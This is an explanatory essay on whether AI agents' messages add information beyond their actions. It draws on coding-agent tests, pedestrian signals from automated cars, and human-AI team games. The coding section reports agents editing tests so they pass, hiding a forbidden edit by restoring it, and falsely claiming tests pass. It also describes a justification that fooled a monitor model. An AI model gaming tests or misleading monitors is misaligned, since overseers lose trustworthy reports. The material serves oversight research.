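# Whether AI systems' stated plans add information beyond their observable actions

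## What it means for a statement to add information

AI systems that take actions produce two kinds of evidence about themselves. One is their behaviour, such as the files a program edits, the commands it runs, or the moment a vehicle begins to brake. The other is their statements about what they are doing, have done or will do, such as plans, progress messages and closing reports. Supervisors often have both, which raises the question of how much the statements add for someone who can already see the behaviour.

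A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading and editing files, running commands and receiving the results until it treats the task as finished. Suppose a programmer asks one to fix a bug in a project where an automated test is failing. The test runs the code and compares the result with an expected value. The agent changes the expected value from 4 to 5, and the test passes. This corrects the test if 4 was a mistake, but hides a bug if 4 was right. Unless something else in the project shows which value is right, the programmer cannot tell from the edit what it was for.

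Both readings are realistic. Labuschagne, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2017), in *Measuring the Cost of Regression Testing in Practice*, looked at how the developers of 61 Java projects resolved their test failures. Excluding tests that fail at random, a bug in the code caused 74% of the failures, and an incorrect or obsolete test caused the other 26%. So editing the test is sometimes the right repair. Coding agents seem to edit existing tests less often than people do. Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, compared 114,134 merged code contributions in 391 Java repositories and found that, for contributions of equal size, the odds of changing an existing test were 0.70 to 0.76 times as high when an agent had taken part. They also point out that changing a test is demanding because whoever does it has to understand what the test checks and why it should change;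 the edit itself does not show that reason.

### What the observer has to go on

An explicit signal is anything a system produces to say what it is doing, has done or will do. A coding agent may state a plan before it starts, send messages while it works, explain a choice when asked, and write a completion report on what it did and achieved. Many models also generate a reasoning trace, the text in which they work towards an answer or action. The trace fits the definition imperfectly, because the model produces it to reach an answer rather than to inform an observer, but supervisors use it in the same way as the other signals.

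Behavioural cues, by contrast, are whatever an observer can infer from the actions alone. *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024) distinguishes explicit communication, which people interpret directly, from implicit communication, which requires more inference.

An action log records what a software agent does, and the surrounding software normally writes it, not the agent. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a study of how to reward coding agents in training, describes logs that hold every command, file inspection, test run, network access and edit behind a piece of code, which is much more than the finished files show. *The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) reports a run in which Google's model Gemini 3.8 Flash edited a test that its instructions had placed off limits and restored it on the next turn, so the edit appeared in the log but not in the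 final files. An observer who compares an agent's messages only with the finished files will credit the messages with adding information that was already in the log.

Because the agent and the log are separate sources, a reviewer can check one against the other. The review rubric in *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding agent, has a category for cases where the agent claims in its final message that the tests pass but the log contains no passing run.

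### The definition, with numbers

Let Y stand for what the observer wants to know, here whether the edit corrects a wrong test or hides a fault. Let A stand for the actions the observer has seen, here the edit, and M for the message. The added information is the conditional mutual information between Y and M given A:

I(Y;M|A) = H(Y|A) − H(Y|A,M)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The vertical bar means "given", so H(Y|A) is the observer's uncertainty about Y after seeing the actions, and H(Y|A,M) is the uncertainty after also reading the message. Both are averaged over many runs. The difference between them is the average uncertainty that the message removes.

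Suppose the agent makes the same edit in 100 runs. In 50 of them the edit corrects a wrong test, and in the other 50 it hides a fault in the code. The agent writes "correcting the test" in all of the first 50 runs and in 10 of the second 50. In the remaining 40, it says the edit is there to make broken code pass.

| | Agent writes "correcting the test" | Agent states that it is hiding a fault | Total |
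|---|---|---|---|
| Edit corrects a wrong test | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Edit hides a fault | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

An observer who sees only the edit has one bit of uncertainty and can expect to guess right in 50 of 100 runs. With the message, the observer guesses right in 90. The 40 open admissions leave no doubt, and 50 of the 60 runs marked "correcting the test" are real corrections, so guessing "correction" for those 60 is wrong 10 times. That 50-to-10 split leaves 0.65 bits of uncertainty in 60% of the runs, or 0.39 bits on average across all 100. The message therefore provides an average of 0.61 bits of information.

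Without the condition on A, a message scores well for repeating what the observer has just watched. *Measuring Information in Text Explanations* (2023) uses an unconditional measure, the mutual information between an explanation and the result it explains. *REV* (2022), a method for scoring the written rationales that accompany a model's answers, comes closer to the conditional measure because it counts only what a rationale contributes beyond a vacuous one. The normalized simulatability gain, a score for how far an explanation helps someone predict a model's next decisions, also requires a baseline without the explanation.

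In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) condition on the prompt instead. Their monitor is a model that reads another model's prompt X and reasoning trace Z and predicts some attribute Y of the output, such as whether a piece of code games its tests. They prove that the trace can raise the accuracy of the best possible monitor by at most √(2·I(Y;Z|X)). In their set-up, the prompt and output together determine Y, apart from chance, so a monitor that could also see the output would gain nothing from the trace. The edited test is different because the action does not determine its purpose.

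The same bound holds with actions in place of the prompt, though it is a loose one. For the 0.61 bits in the example it permits a gain of 92 percentage points, and the observer gets 40. There may even be information and no gain in accuracy at all. Suppose 80 edits in 100 hide a fault, and the message "correcting the test" accompanies 20 of those and 15 of the 20 real corrections. The message then shifts the chance of a hidden fault from 80% to either 57% or 92%, which is worth about 0.12 bits, but "hidden fault" remains the better guess in both cases and the observer is right 80 times with or without it. (A reviewer with time to inspect only some of the edits would still be glad to have it.)

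### Redundant, empty and misleading messages

A true message adds no information about Y if the action already determines Y. Suppose the agent replaces the comparison in the test with a statement that can never fail, and Y is whether the test still checks anything. The observer can see from the changed line that it doesn't, so H(Y|A) is zero. If the agent then writes "this test no longer checks the result", the message is accurate but redundant.

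Whether a message adds information depends on what the observer wants to know. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written specification, so that an agent could pass only by violating the specification. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 was told not to modify the tests, but it reversed an incorrect assertion and added a comment about how Python treats classes. The comment adds nothing about whether the agent broke this rule, since the edit alone proves that it did. It does help an observer judge whether the original assertion was sound, because it gives a fair reason why it was not.

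A message also adds nothing if the agent uses the same words every time. If "correcting the test" accompanies all 100 edits, half of the messages are true, but they don't help an observer tell the 50 corrections from the 50 hidden faults. A guess about any one edit still has a 50% chance of being right. Economists who study cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send and bind nobody, ask when a sender has any reason to vary its words.

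Messages that add no information can still mislead a reader who believes them. Suppose 80 of the 100 edits hide a fault, and the agent claims a correction in every one. An observer who ignores the messages and knows the 80% rate guesses "hidden fault" each time and is right 80 times. A reader who believes the agent guesses "correction" each time and is right 20 times. The messages add zero information, as in the previous case, and zero is the minimum because conditional mutual information is never negative. An ideal reader can disregard useless messages, so the loss of 60 right answers comes from this reader's trust in them.

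Information in this sense is different from truthfulness, which researchers usually call faithfulness. An explanation, trace or report is faithful if it matches what produced or made up the behaviour. The message about the gutted test was faithful but redundant. An agent that always stated the opposite of its purpose would never be faithful, but its messages would still carry a full bit of information, enough for a reader who had noticed the pattern to identify its purpose every time.

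None of these figures can be calculated without knowing Y, which is the hard part outside a thought experiment. ImpossibleBench avoids this problem by using tasks that can only be passed through a violation. Its rates are now out of date. GPT-5 passed 54% of one set of impossible repair tasks in 2025, whereas Zhang, testing three models from 2026 on a handful of the same tasks, saw no edits to protected tests in 46 runs without added social pressure or false permissions. Zhang counts edits using tool events and checks on the protected files, not the agents' own accounts, which establishes what an agent did. Zhang notes that a reasoning trace may show that a model noticed a conflict, but does not establish that the model is sincere.

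### Whether the receiver uses it

I(Y;M|A) describes what an ideal reader, who knows how often each message goes with each purpose, could extract. Real readers may extract less. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) distinguish the two in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. In one of their examples, a physician deciding on a biopsy has a chest image, a model's risk score and an explanation of the score, perhaps a map of the regions that influenced it. They prove that if software computes the explanation from the image and the score alone, the explanation adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both. Any benefit has to come from human limits. For example, the map may help the physician find something in the image that she would otherwise have missed.

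Guo and colleagues therefore separately measure how people's decisions change when they receive the explanation. They cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, in which explanations did not significantly improve decision quality.

The proof covers any message that someone could compute from what the observer already has. A summary of an agent's log is one such message, so it can only save the reader time or attention, though this may help a lot when the log is several thousand lines long. The proof does not cover a statement of purpose that varies with something the log does not contain. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given model's statements vary in this way.

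Automated monitors that read a model's reasoning also fall short, and Anwar and colleagues divide their shortfall into two errors that add up. The information gap is the error from failing to infer from the reasoning what the model will do. Elicitation error occurs when the monitor infers this correctly but still misjudges the attribute it is looking for. They expect elicitation error to be the larger error for current models.

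One of the monitoring failures that Zhong and colleagues describe looks like elicitation error. The task was to stop a piece of database software from relying on outdated option names. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that preferred the outdated name whenever both were present, because the planted test required it, and justified this as "backward compatibility". The monitor, Claude Opus 4, could see the code and accepted the justification. The case illustrates how words can mislead a reader who also has the actions, but it does not measure how much the justification impaired the monitor's judgment. Measuring that would require the same monitor to judge the same code with the justification removed.

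### Whether it comes in time

An observer who can still intervene wants to know what the agent will do, and at that point A contains only the actions so far. Suppose an agent would delete a test file in 10 of 100 runs unless stopped, announces the deletion beforehand in 8 of those 10, and never announces a deletion in the other 90. A programmer who reads the announcements as they arrive can stop 8 deletions. If she reads the complete log the next morning instead, she is too late to stop any, and the announcements add nothing about whether the file is gone because the logged actions already show all 10 deletions.

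Advance notice stops adding information once the action can be observed, but a statement of purpose may still add information afterward. The message about the corrected test still adds 0.61 bits after the edit, because the finished edit is as ambiguous as the edit in progress. A researcher who compares messages with completed logs will therefore undervalue plans and warnings, and should specify the time of comparison before calling a message redundant.

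### Actions chosen to communicate

A system can choose its actions partly for what an observer will infer from them, so those actions are not always a fixed baseline for measuring what its statements add. *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication* (2018) treats a robot's movements as implicit communication because people often have to infer from context what the robot is about to do.

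Researchers in robot planning have named several versions of the idea. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, explain them with a robot that crosses a grid and cannot go backwards. If the observer does not know which of three goals the robot is heading for, a legible route rules out the alternatives early. Even an efficient route is not legible if its first moves suit all three goals. If the observer already knows the goal, a route is explicable when it is close to what the observer expects. A robot with a protruding arm might do better to keep away from a wall, but an observer who does not know about the arm expects it to go straight, so the detour looks odd. A third property, predictability, depends on how many ways of finishing the route remain after the first steps.

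A legible first step lowers H(Y|A), so any message can add less. With three equally likely goals, the observer starts with 1.58 bits of uncertainty. A message that names the goal adds nothing if the first step already singles out that goal, and adds all 1.58 bits if the step suits all three. In the failing-test example, a coding agent could do something similar by first running a short calculation that derives the value 5 from the specification, so that the log would contain the grounds for the edit.

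Chakraborti and colleagues add that legibility is more useful while a plan is under way, since the final state may reveal the goal anyway. They make an exception for compatible goals, because the final state may satisfy several at once.

Messages and legible behaviour can substitute for each other. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, treat a message as a correction to the observer's understanding of the robot, and look for a set of messages that raises the plan's explicability or legibility score. The robot with the protruding arm can take the expected route, at some disadvantage to itself, or keep to the detour and tell the observer about the arm. Which is better depends on the drawbacks of the detour and of the explanation, which their planning methods can weigh against each other. They also show that a planner can use the same model of the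 observer to conceal a goal or construct a lie.

To compare such signals for actual observers, an experiment needs baseline clips in which the robot gives no signal. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) showed 210 people ten short videos each of a four-legged robot, drawn from a set of 78, and asked them to predict its next action and rate their confidence and trust. The robot signalled through expressive movement, lights, text or sound. Some clips had no signal, some had one, some had several that agreed, and some had signals that conflicted.

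## Automated vehicles' light signals compared with their braking

A pedestrian crossing a road without traffic lights has to judge whether an approaching car will let her go first. She can watch whether it slows down, and a human driver may also wave or nod. A driverless car may have nobody at the wheel to do this, so designers have proposed external displays, such as a band of light around the windscreen, a symbol or the word "WALK", to show that the car is giving way. Researchers call these displays external human-machine interfaces, or eHMIs.

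The display is an explicit signal, and the car's speed, distance and deceleration are behavioural cues. An experimenter can vary them separately, for instance by having a simulated car brake with its light off or drive on with its light on. Whether the car stopped is also easier to establish than the purpose of a coding agent's edit, because anyone watching can see it.

### Where the display changes the decision

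Dey, Matviienko and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating the intention of an automated vehicle to pedestrians*, combined display messages with different driving behaviours. The display helped convince pedestrians that the car would yield, and its effect was greatest when the car was moving slowly enough not to be an obvious threat but fast enough to leave doubt about whether it would stop.

*Learning to interpret novel eHMI* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2022) summarises a test-track experiment by Dey's group in which people moved a slider to show how willing they were to cross. The car's external display affected this willingness when the car braked early or gently, but not when it braked hard or kept its speed, presumably because people could already tell from the car's motion whether to cross.

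Lee and colleagues' own experiment shows in more detail where the display matters. They put 40 people in a simulator at the University of Leeds, a nine-by-four-metre room with a projected street they could walk across. Two cars approached from the right at 25, 30 or 35 mph, two to five seconds apart, and participants could cross between them. In half of the trials, the second car began to brake 38.5 metres away and stopped 2.5 metres short of the crossing point. In half of these braking trials, a signal came on as the braking began. For 20 participants the signal was flashing headlights, and for the other 20 it was a new design, a slowly pulsing cyan light band around the windscreen. Each person completed 144 trials.

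Everyone crossed in the braking trials, so the signal could affect only when they crossed. Without a signal, most people crossed either while the car was more than 42.5 metres away or once it had almost stopped. The cars took roughly 4.6 to 6.5 seconds to stop, so people who waited until the braking was unmistakable had a long wait. The flashing headlights led some of them to cross earlier, when the car was up to 32 metres away.

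On average, people set off 1.10 seconds earlier with flashing headlights than without, and 0.21 seconds earlier with the light band. The difference between the two designs was large (partial eta squared 0.31). The table breaks down the headlight result, using Lee and colleagues' average starting times for each condition. Each cell shows the distance between the two cars before braking (speed multiplied by time gap), followed by how much earlier people set off when the headlights flashed. An asterisk marks differences that met the study's strict significance threshold of 0.001.

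| Speed and braking rate | 2 s gap | 3 s gap | 4 s gap | 5 s gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph, 1.73 m/s² | 22 m: 2.2 s* | 34 m: 1.7 s* | 45 m: 1.5 s* | 56 m: 0.5 s |
| 30 mph, 2.50 m/s² | 27 m: 2.0 s* | 40 m: 1.5 s* | 54 m: 0.6 s | 67 m: 0.5 s |
| 35 mph, 3.40 m/s² | 31 m: 1.6 s* | 47 m: 0.8 s | 63 m: −0.2 s | 78 m: 0.4 s |

The signal had a clear effect at all six gaps of up to 45 metres and at none of the longer ones. Timing probably explains the difference. If the second car was 60 metres back when the first one passed, the road was free well before the braking or flashing began, and many people crossed based on the distance alone. The signal mattered when the car was closer and already braking, but had not yet slowed enough to convince people that it would stop.

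Every car stopped over the same 36 metres, so the faster ones braked harder, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of speed from that of deceleration. The light band passed the threshold in only one of the 12 conditions, at 30 mph with a two-second gap.

Flashing headlights led participants to cross a second earlier but barely changed how safe they felt. They rated their safety at 3.38 out of 4 with the flashing and 3.36 without it, so a questionnaire alone would have missed most of the signal's effect.

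Displays that warn people to wait seem to add less. In *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024), an animated pedestrian icon on a yielding car shortened decisions by more than a second compared with the other changes to the car's exterior. A flashing icon on a car that was not yielding did not significantly change decision times, although people found it clearer. The paper attributes this to the predominant role of the car's motion. Pedestrians already have a reason to wait when a car keeps coming at full speed, so the warning would be redundant.

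### Light before and after the start of braking

In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (2020), Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues also used the Leeds simulator, and they varied when the light came on. Sixty people each faced 50 approaches by a single car, which came round a blind corner at 30 mph. In every block of 12 ordinary trials, the car yielded in eight and drove past in four. A bright white light band pulsed in six of the eight yielding trials and never when the car drove past. For one group it came on a second before the car began to brake, and for the other a second after.

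Before any braking, yielding and non-yielding cars moved identically, so a pedestrian who knew these frequencies would put the chance of yielding at two in three, which leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty. If the light came on at this stage, the car was certain to yield, and if it stayed off, the chance fell to one in three. The average remaining uncertainty was 0.46 bits, so the light added 0.46 bits of information. Once the car had visibly slowed, the light added no information about whether it was yielding.

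That last step holds only if pedestrians notice the slowing. The late light came on one second after braking began, when the car had lost only 17% to 22% of its speed. An ideal observer would have needed no light by then, but the participants still entered the road earlier with the late light than with none. Lee and colleagues point out that people are not good at detecting subtle changes in speed, especially from far away. On Guo and colleagues' analysis, this kind of human limit lets an explanation help even when it contains nothing new. The group with the early light entered the road about 0.8 standard deviations earlier than the group with the late light, as one would expect from advance notice.

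### When the light is wrong

After three blocks, each participant had seen the light 18 times, and each time the car had stopped. On trial 37 the light came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car kept its speed and reached the crossing 2.8 seconds later. Thirty-five percent of the participants were on the road when it passed. Some were more than a metre in, so the car hit them. They had started walking as soon as the light came on and realised too late that the car was not slowing down.

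General carelessness is unlikely to explain this. Kaleefathullah and colleagues had excluded seven participants who kept walking out in front of cars that were not yielding, and the remaining 53 almost never did so when the light was off. The light was misleading in the sense defined earlier, because the people who relied on it did worse than they would have by watching the car.

Their confidence was still reasonable as an estimate. With 18 stops out of 18, a standard formula (Laplace's rule of succession) puts the chance of another stop at 95%. On a real street, saving a second or two does not justify a 5% chance of being run over, so even a light with a perfect record over 18 encounters gives a pedestrian too little reason to stop watching the car.

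Kaleefathullah and colleagues conclude that people become prone to misusing a display after repeated exposure. Their experiment does not quite establish that exposure is the cause, because no participant encountered a failure on the first trial. The consent form also explained what the light meant, so some participants may have relied on that explanation from the start.

Trust fell to about 2 out of 10 in the failure trials and recovered almost at once, but behaviour changed for longer. In the next block, people waited longer before entering the road. At a second failure, on trial 50, nobody in one of the two timing groups was on the road when the car passed, but some people in the other group were. The researchers suspect that the first group had learned to wait briefly and check the car's motion.

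Dey and colleagues reached the more reassuring conclusion that pedestrians do not blindly trust a display but rely on the car's movement when the two conflict. The results are partly compatible, since about two-thirds of the people in the simulator did not end up in front of the car. How people respond may also matter, because participants on the test track that Lee and colleagues describe could move the slider back when the car failed to slow, whereas a pedestrian who has stepped into the road has much less opportunity to reverse her decision. An average of stated willingness can also look sensible even when a minority of pedestrians get hit.

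This can happen even when the light works correctly. A car might detect two pedestrians, signal that it is yielding, and stop for the one further down the road. The signal would be true, but the nearer pedestrian could still walk into the car's path. Kaleefathullah and colleagues give this as a realistic version of their failure trial.

Braking has the same ambiguity, since a car may slow down for the traffic ahead and not for the person at the kerb. Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024), in *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?*, tested this with 30 people wearing virtual-reality headsets. Participants crossed more often when the car was yielding to them, so its motion gave them some idea of whom it was braking for. They were also more likely to cross when it flashed its headlights than when it showed a new light band or no signal. Even when the braking is obvious, a display could add information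 by identifying the intended pedestrian, which a general message that the car is yielding does not do.

### Whether pedestrians have to learn the signal

Lee, Madigan and colleagues deliberately told their participants nothing about the signals. In the first block, participants crossed an average of 1.4 seconds earlier when the headlights flashed, but only 0.04 seconds earlier with the light band. The band's effect rose to just under 0.3 seconds in the second and third blocks, so people needed a block with 12 examples before it affected them.

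Visibility explained part of the difference. When asked to press a button as soon as they saw the signal, people noticed the headlights at 31.3 metres and the band at 27.8. But the band prompted hardly any early crossings even once it was visible, and Lee and colleagues think the familiar meaning of the headlights mattered more. That meaning comes purely from custom. Britain's Highway Code tells drivers to flash their headlights only to let others know that they are there, but many drivers flash them to show that they are giving way.

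The effect of the headlights shrank with practice, from 1.4 seconds in the first block to about 0.9 in the later ones. With the headlights, participants set off slightly sooner in the last block than in the first, so they had not lost confidence in the signal. Without the headlights, their start times fell even more, from 3.3 seconds after the first car passed to 2.5. Lee and colleagues suggest that participants had learned how the cars behaved. If so, the signal added less because participants had become better at reading the braking, and a short experiment with a novel car will overstate how much a display helps people who meet that car every day.

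Instruction can replace some of this practice. *Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian–Automated Driving Vehicle Interaction* (2021) argues that pedestrians may not fully recognise a car's intention from a display unless someone explains the reasoning behind it. It reports that, after instruction, hesitation, trust and feelings of danger improved to the levels found with a human-driven car. Kaleefathullah and colleagues' participants, who had read what the light meant, rated the car's behaviour as easy to understand from the beginning. However, the researchers had also made the light band brighter because people in pilot tests sometimes failed to notice it, and they warn that untrained pedestrians might overlook such lights altogether.

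A signal whose meaning people haven't been taught can also convey something its designers did not intend. In *A Study on the Effects of the Dynamic Features of Light-Based eHMI*, people decided whether to cross in front of a braking car whose lights were animated at different speeds. They declined in 93 of 640 trials when the animation was fast and in 44 of 640 when it was slow. The size of the lit area and the animation pattern made no significant difference. The car was braking in all of these trials, so the extra refusals came from the lights alone.

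Understanding a vehicle's message is only part of acting on it, even when the message uses text or symbols. Hochman, Parmet and Oron-Gilad (2020), in *Pedestrians' Understanding of a Fully Autonomous Vehicle's Intent to Stop*, tracked the eyes of 20 people as they looked at street scenes with text or symbols on a red or green background. Participants tended to look at the display before deciding, but they did not necessarily do what it suggested, and they tended to hesitate before complying. They improved over time in all conditions.

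### Whether cars need displays at all

In 2022, de Winter and Dodou's *External human–machine interfaces* asked in its subtitle whether these displays were a "gimmick or necessity". The usual argument that they are necessary is that automation removes the driver, and so removes social interaction from traffic. The experiments only partly support this. People can cross safely without a display by waiting for the car to slow down, so a display mainly saves them time and reassures them. The question was still open in 2025, when Eisele called it a key point of contention in a doctoral thesis, *Effects of Novel eHMIs on Pedestrian-Vehicle Interactions*.

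In *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025), displays on cars that need no driver under any conditions led pedestrians to cross earlier and more confidently. The displays also improved their sense of safety, trust and understanding, and participants overall preferred cars to have one. Crossing earlier and more confidently is a benefit as long as the display is right, but it also put a third of Kaleefathullah and colleagues' participants in front of a moving car.

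*Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* (2026) notes that displays shorten a crossing by around one second, and that one could argue this is too little to justify the cost of the technology. The paper therefore uses ordinary motion as a baseline in its questionnaire, treating it as if it were a display. In this baseline, the car slows, stops and rolls back slightly, as a petrol car normally does. Any proposed light or symbol can then be compared with what a car conveys through its motion alone.

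A new kind of light may save less than a second per crossing. In Lee, Madigan and colleagues' experiment, headlights, which cars already have, saved a second, while the purpose-built light band saved a fifth of a second. A second per crossing could still add up for traffic flow, which Lee and colleagues count as a benefit, but on their figures the case for additional hardware is weak unless people learn to read it much better than they did in 144 trials. The drawback of headlights is that human drivers also flash them for other reasons, so a pedestrian could mistake a warning for an invitation to cross.

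Most of this evidence comes from one pedestrian and one or two cars on a single lane. In virtual reality, *eHMI for All* (2026) investigates how external communication affects manual drivers and cyclists as well as pedestrians, and *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026) uses eye tracking to examine how displays interfere with pedestrians' behaviour on streets with several lanes. Early crossing is more dangerous on these streets because a light that correctly signals that one car is stopping gives no information about the car in the next lane. A pedestrian who sets off sooner because of the light has less time to check the other lanes.

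## How human teammates weigh an agent's messages against its performance

Someone who works alongside an artificial agent can watch it succeed or fail many times, whereas a pedestrian meets an automated car for only a few seconds. If the agent also announces its intentions, the person can judge it by its messages as well as its results. Researchers study this with cooperative games, where they can record the team's score and then ask the players what they thought of the agent.

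### Trust and score in a shared kitchen

Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian (2023), in *Trusting Artificial Agents*, had human participants play a version of the video game Overcooked with a program that followed a basic planning algorithm. The participant and the program each controlled a cook in a shared kitchen, and together they tried to complete as many recipes as they could in 50 seconds. To complete a recipe, they had to put onions and tomatoes in a pot, fetch a dish and carry the food to a serving area.

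Sixty people played 50 rounds each. Half saw only the kitchen, while the other half also saw the program's intentions at three levels, which psychologists call distal, proximal and motor (roughly, the overall aim, the immediate aim and the movement itself).

At the end, participants rated 23 statements about their partner. Those who had seen the intentions trusted the program more (p = 0.028) and thought it had contributed more to the team (p = 0.019). They also tended to find the teamwork more fluent, but this difference narrowly missed significance at the 0.05 level. Scores for the quality of the working alliance did not differ. Team scores rose with practice, but seeing the intentions had no significant effect on them (p = 0.370).

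The difference in trust was modest. The test statistic implies that a randomly chosen person who had seen the intentions would report more trust than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 64% of the time, counting ties as half. No difference would be 50%. The p-values appear to come from one-sided tests, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.056 for trust, so the result needs replication.

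Despite its subtitle, "Communication Trumps Performance", the paper's experiment did not compare the two. Both groups played with the same program, so its competence never varied. Trust rose without any improvement in the score, but the experiment does not show how much trust a better or worse cook would have gained or lost. Le Guillou and colleagues do not deny that performance matters, and they suggest changing the program's behaviour or speed in later experiments.

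People who saw the program's intentions pressed fewer keys (p = 0.046) but took about the same number of useful actions, such as picking up an ingredient or delivering a dish. Le Guillou and colleagues interpret this as more efficient play. However, teams scored higher when participants did more, and lower when participants thought the program had contributed more. The researchers infer that acting alone worked better in this game than trying to coordinate with the program. If so, knowing where the program was heading was of little use, and the display could have been informative without improving the score.

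The display affected people's ratings of the program's contribution more than it affected the actual contribution, which suggests that people became more generous towards the program without becoming more accurate. The comparison is rough because the ratings used a five-point agreement scale, which does not translate into a share of the work. Le Guillou and colleagues recommend asking for a percentage next time.

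### An agent that displays its guess about its teammate

Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025), in *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, tested an agent that showed its current estimate of the human player's goal instead of announcing a plan of its own.

In their game, the player walks to one of several numbered stations, and an agent called the fetcher must bring the right tool there without being told which station it is. The pair do better when they need fewer steps. Whenever the player steps away from a station, the fetcher multiplies that station's probability by 0.05 and rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. It commits to a station once that station's probability passes 95%. If two stations are equally likely and the player steps away from one, the other rises to 95.2%, so the fetcher can commit after a single step.

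The analysis covered 279 people in three groups. One group received no information about the fetcher's estimates, another always saw which stations the fetcher still considered viable, and the third could click a button to see them. Everyone played each of four increasingly difficult scenarios three times. The groups did not differ significantly in number of steps (p = 0.965), time taken (p = 0.928), satisfaction (p = 0.11) or mental workload (p = 0.235).

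According to the paper's subtitle, sharing these estimates nonetheless "boosts collaboration perception". That claim is based on written comments, which ChatGPT sorted into themes and the first author checked. Among players without the display, 36% described being confused by the fetcher, while 49% of those who always saw the display described deliberately trying to influence the fetcher. These comments suggest that the display changed how some people approached the game, but given the satisfaction scores, they are weak evidence that players valued the partnership more. The paper lists no trust scale among its measures.

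Amitai and colleagues suspect that the display may have overloaded players at critical moments, which an average workload rating could miss. The display may also have added little information. The fetcher computed its estimates from the player's own moves by a fixed rule, so by Guo and colleagues' proof, a player who knew the rule could have worked out the estimates without the display. Players did not know the rule at first, but they could learn a lot about it from the fetcher's movements. Across the three groups, 65% of players noted that the fetcher responded to the direction they walked.

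A message may be more useful if it tells the person what to do. *Planning with verbal communication for human-robot collaboration* describes experiments with a robot that could either give its human teammate commands or explain its own behavior. The paper reports that commands were the most effective way to communicate objectives and that people still trusted the robot, but recommends using explanations judiciously.

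### Moves that carry meaning in Hanabi

In the card game Hanabi, players need messages from one another because, as *Intentional AI for Hanabi* explains, they can see everyone's cards except their own. Together they try to build a pile in each of five colours, in order from 1 to 5. A player can give a partner a hint about the colour or rank of the partner's cards. A hint is a move as well as a message because it uses a turn and a scarce token.

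Liang, Proft and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Communication of Actionable Information in Human-AI teams*, studied how people and artificial partners in the card game Hanabi communicate more than their hints literally state. Suppose the red pile contains only the 1, and a player's partner tells her that one of her cards is red. The standard deck has nine other red cards, two of which are 2s, so if she has seen none of them, the literal hint gives her a two in nine chance of being able to play the card. But if her partner gives such hints only when a card is playable, she can be sure that it is a 2. The extra information comes from the partner's choice to use a hint token on that card at that moment.

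*An Intentional AI for Hanabi* describes an agent that chooses its hints to convey its intentions, following the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims that a speaker should be relevant and clear. In an experiment with 224 people and 1,211 games, teams of a human and this agent scored significantly higher than teams of a human and an earlier agent of the same basic design. Better communication raised the score here probably because Hanabi players have to decide which card to play without seeing their own cards, whereas people in the kitchen and fetcher games could see most of what they needed on the screen.

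An agent's moves can also affect trust when the score stays the same. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* paired people with two agents without telling them which was which. SmartBot follows rules written by programmers, and Other-Play learned the game through reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful play. Scores with the two agents did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every subjective measure, including how much they trusted it and how well they could interpret its play.

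MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which ran the experiment, reports that strange or seemingly illogical moves damaged trust the most. Most participants considered themselves Hanabi experts, so they presumably had firm expectations about what a move should mean. These results fit the idea that people trust a partner whose moves they can understand, but they don't show that this matters more than competence, because the two agents performed about equally well.

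### Which planned actions are worth announcing

The first few steps of an agent's plan may be the same whatever its goal is, so an observer may learn little at first if the agent announces every step in order. Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, developed a method for choosing the steps that would be most informative to an observer.

The robot keeps two models of the same form. One contains its actual beliefs, goal and plan, and the other estimates what the observer thinks these might be. Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *The Mirror Agent Model*, use this name for the arrangement because the second model mirrors the first. The information gain from announcing an action o is

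IG(o) = log P(o | actual plan) − log P(o)

where both probabilities come from the estimated observer's model, and P(o) is the average over all the plans that the observer considers possible. An action scores highly if it belongs to the actual plan and to few of the alternatives.

Suppose a warehouse robot is equally likely to leave by any of three doors, recharges in half of its possible plans, and always passes through the central corridor. For simplicity, let an action have probability 1 in a plan that contains it and 0 in any other. Announcing the corridor then gives no information, announcing a recharge gives one bit, and naming the door gives 1.58 bits. An action outside the actual plan would score minus infinity, so the method never selects a false announcement.

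When the algorithm chooses several announcements at once, it scores every possible combination, because two actions may reveal much the same thing. A plan of ten steps has 120 possible combinations of three. The algorithm picks the combination with the highest gain and lists its steps in the order the robot will carry them out.

Persiani and Hellström tested the method with ten people and 12 warehouse scenarios. The robot had to collect two objects and leave by one of three doors, and in half of the scenarios it also had to recharge. Participants saw a picture of the warehouse and a growing list of announcements. After each addition, they chose the robot's goal from three options or said they did not know.

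The list followed the information ranking, the order of the plan, or the reverse of the plan. In one scenario, the plan-order list began with the robot going to the central corridor and then to the warehouse doors, while the ranked list began with the two objects it would collect and the door it would leave by. With the ranked list, participants guessed correctly 85% of the time after 20% of the plan, or about two announcements. They needed half of the plan to do as well with the reversed list, and almost all of it with the plan-order list. They reached the right answer significantly earlier with the ranked list than with plan order (p = 0.0014) or reverse order (p = 0.04).

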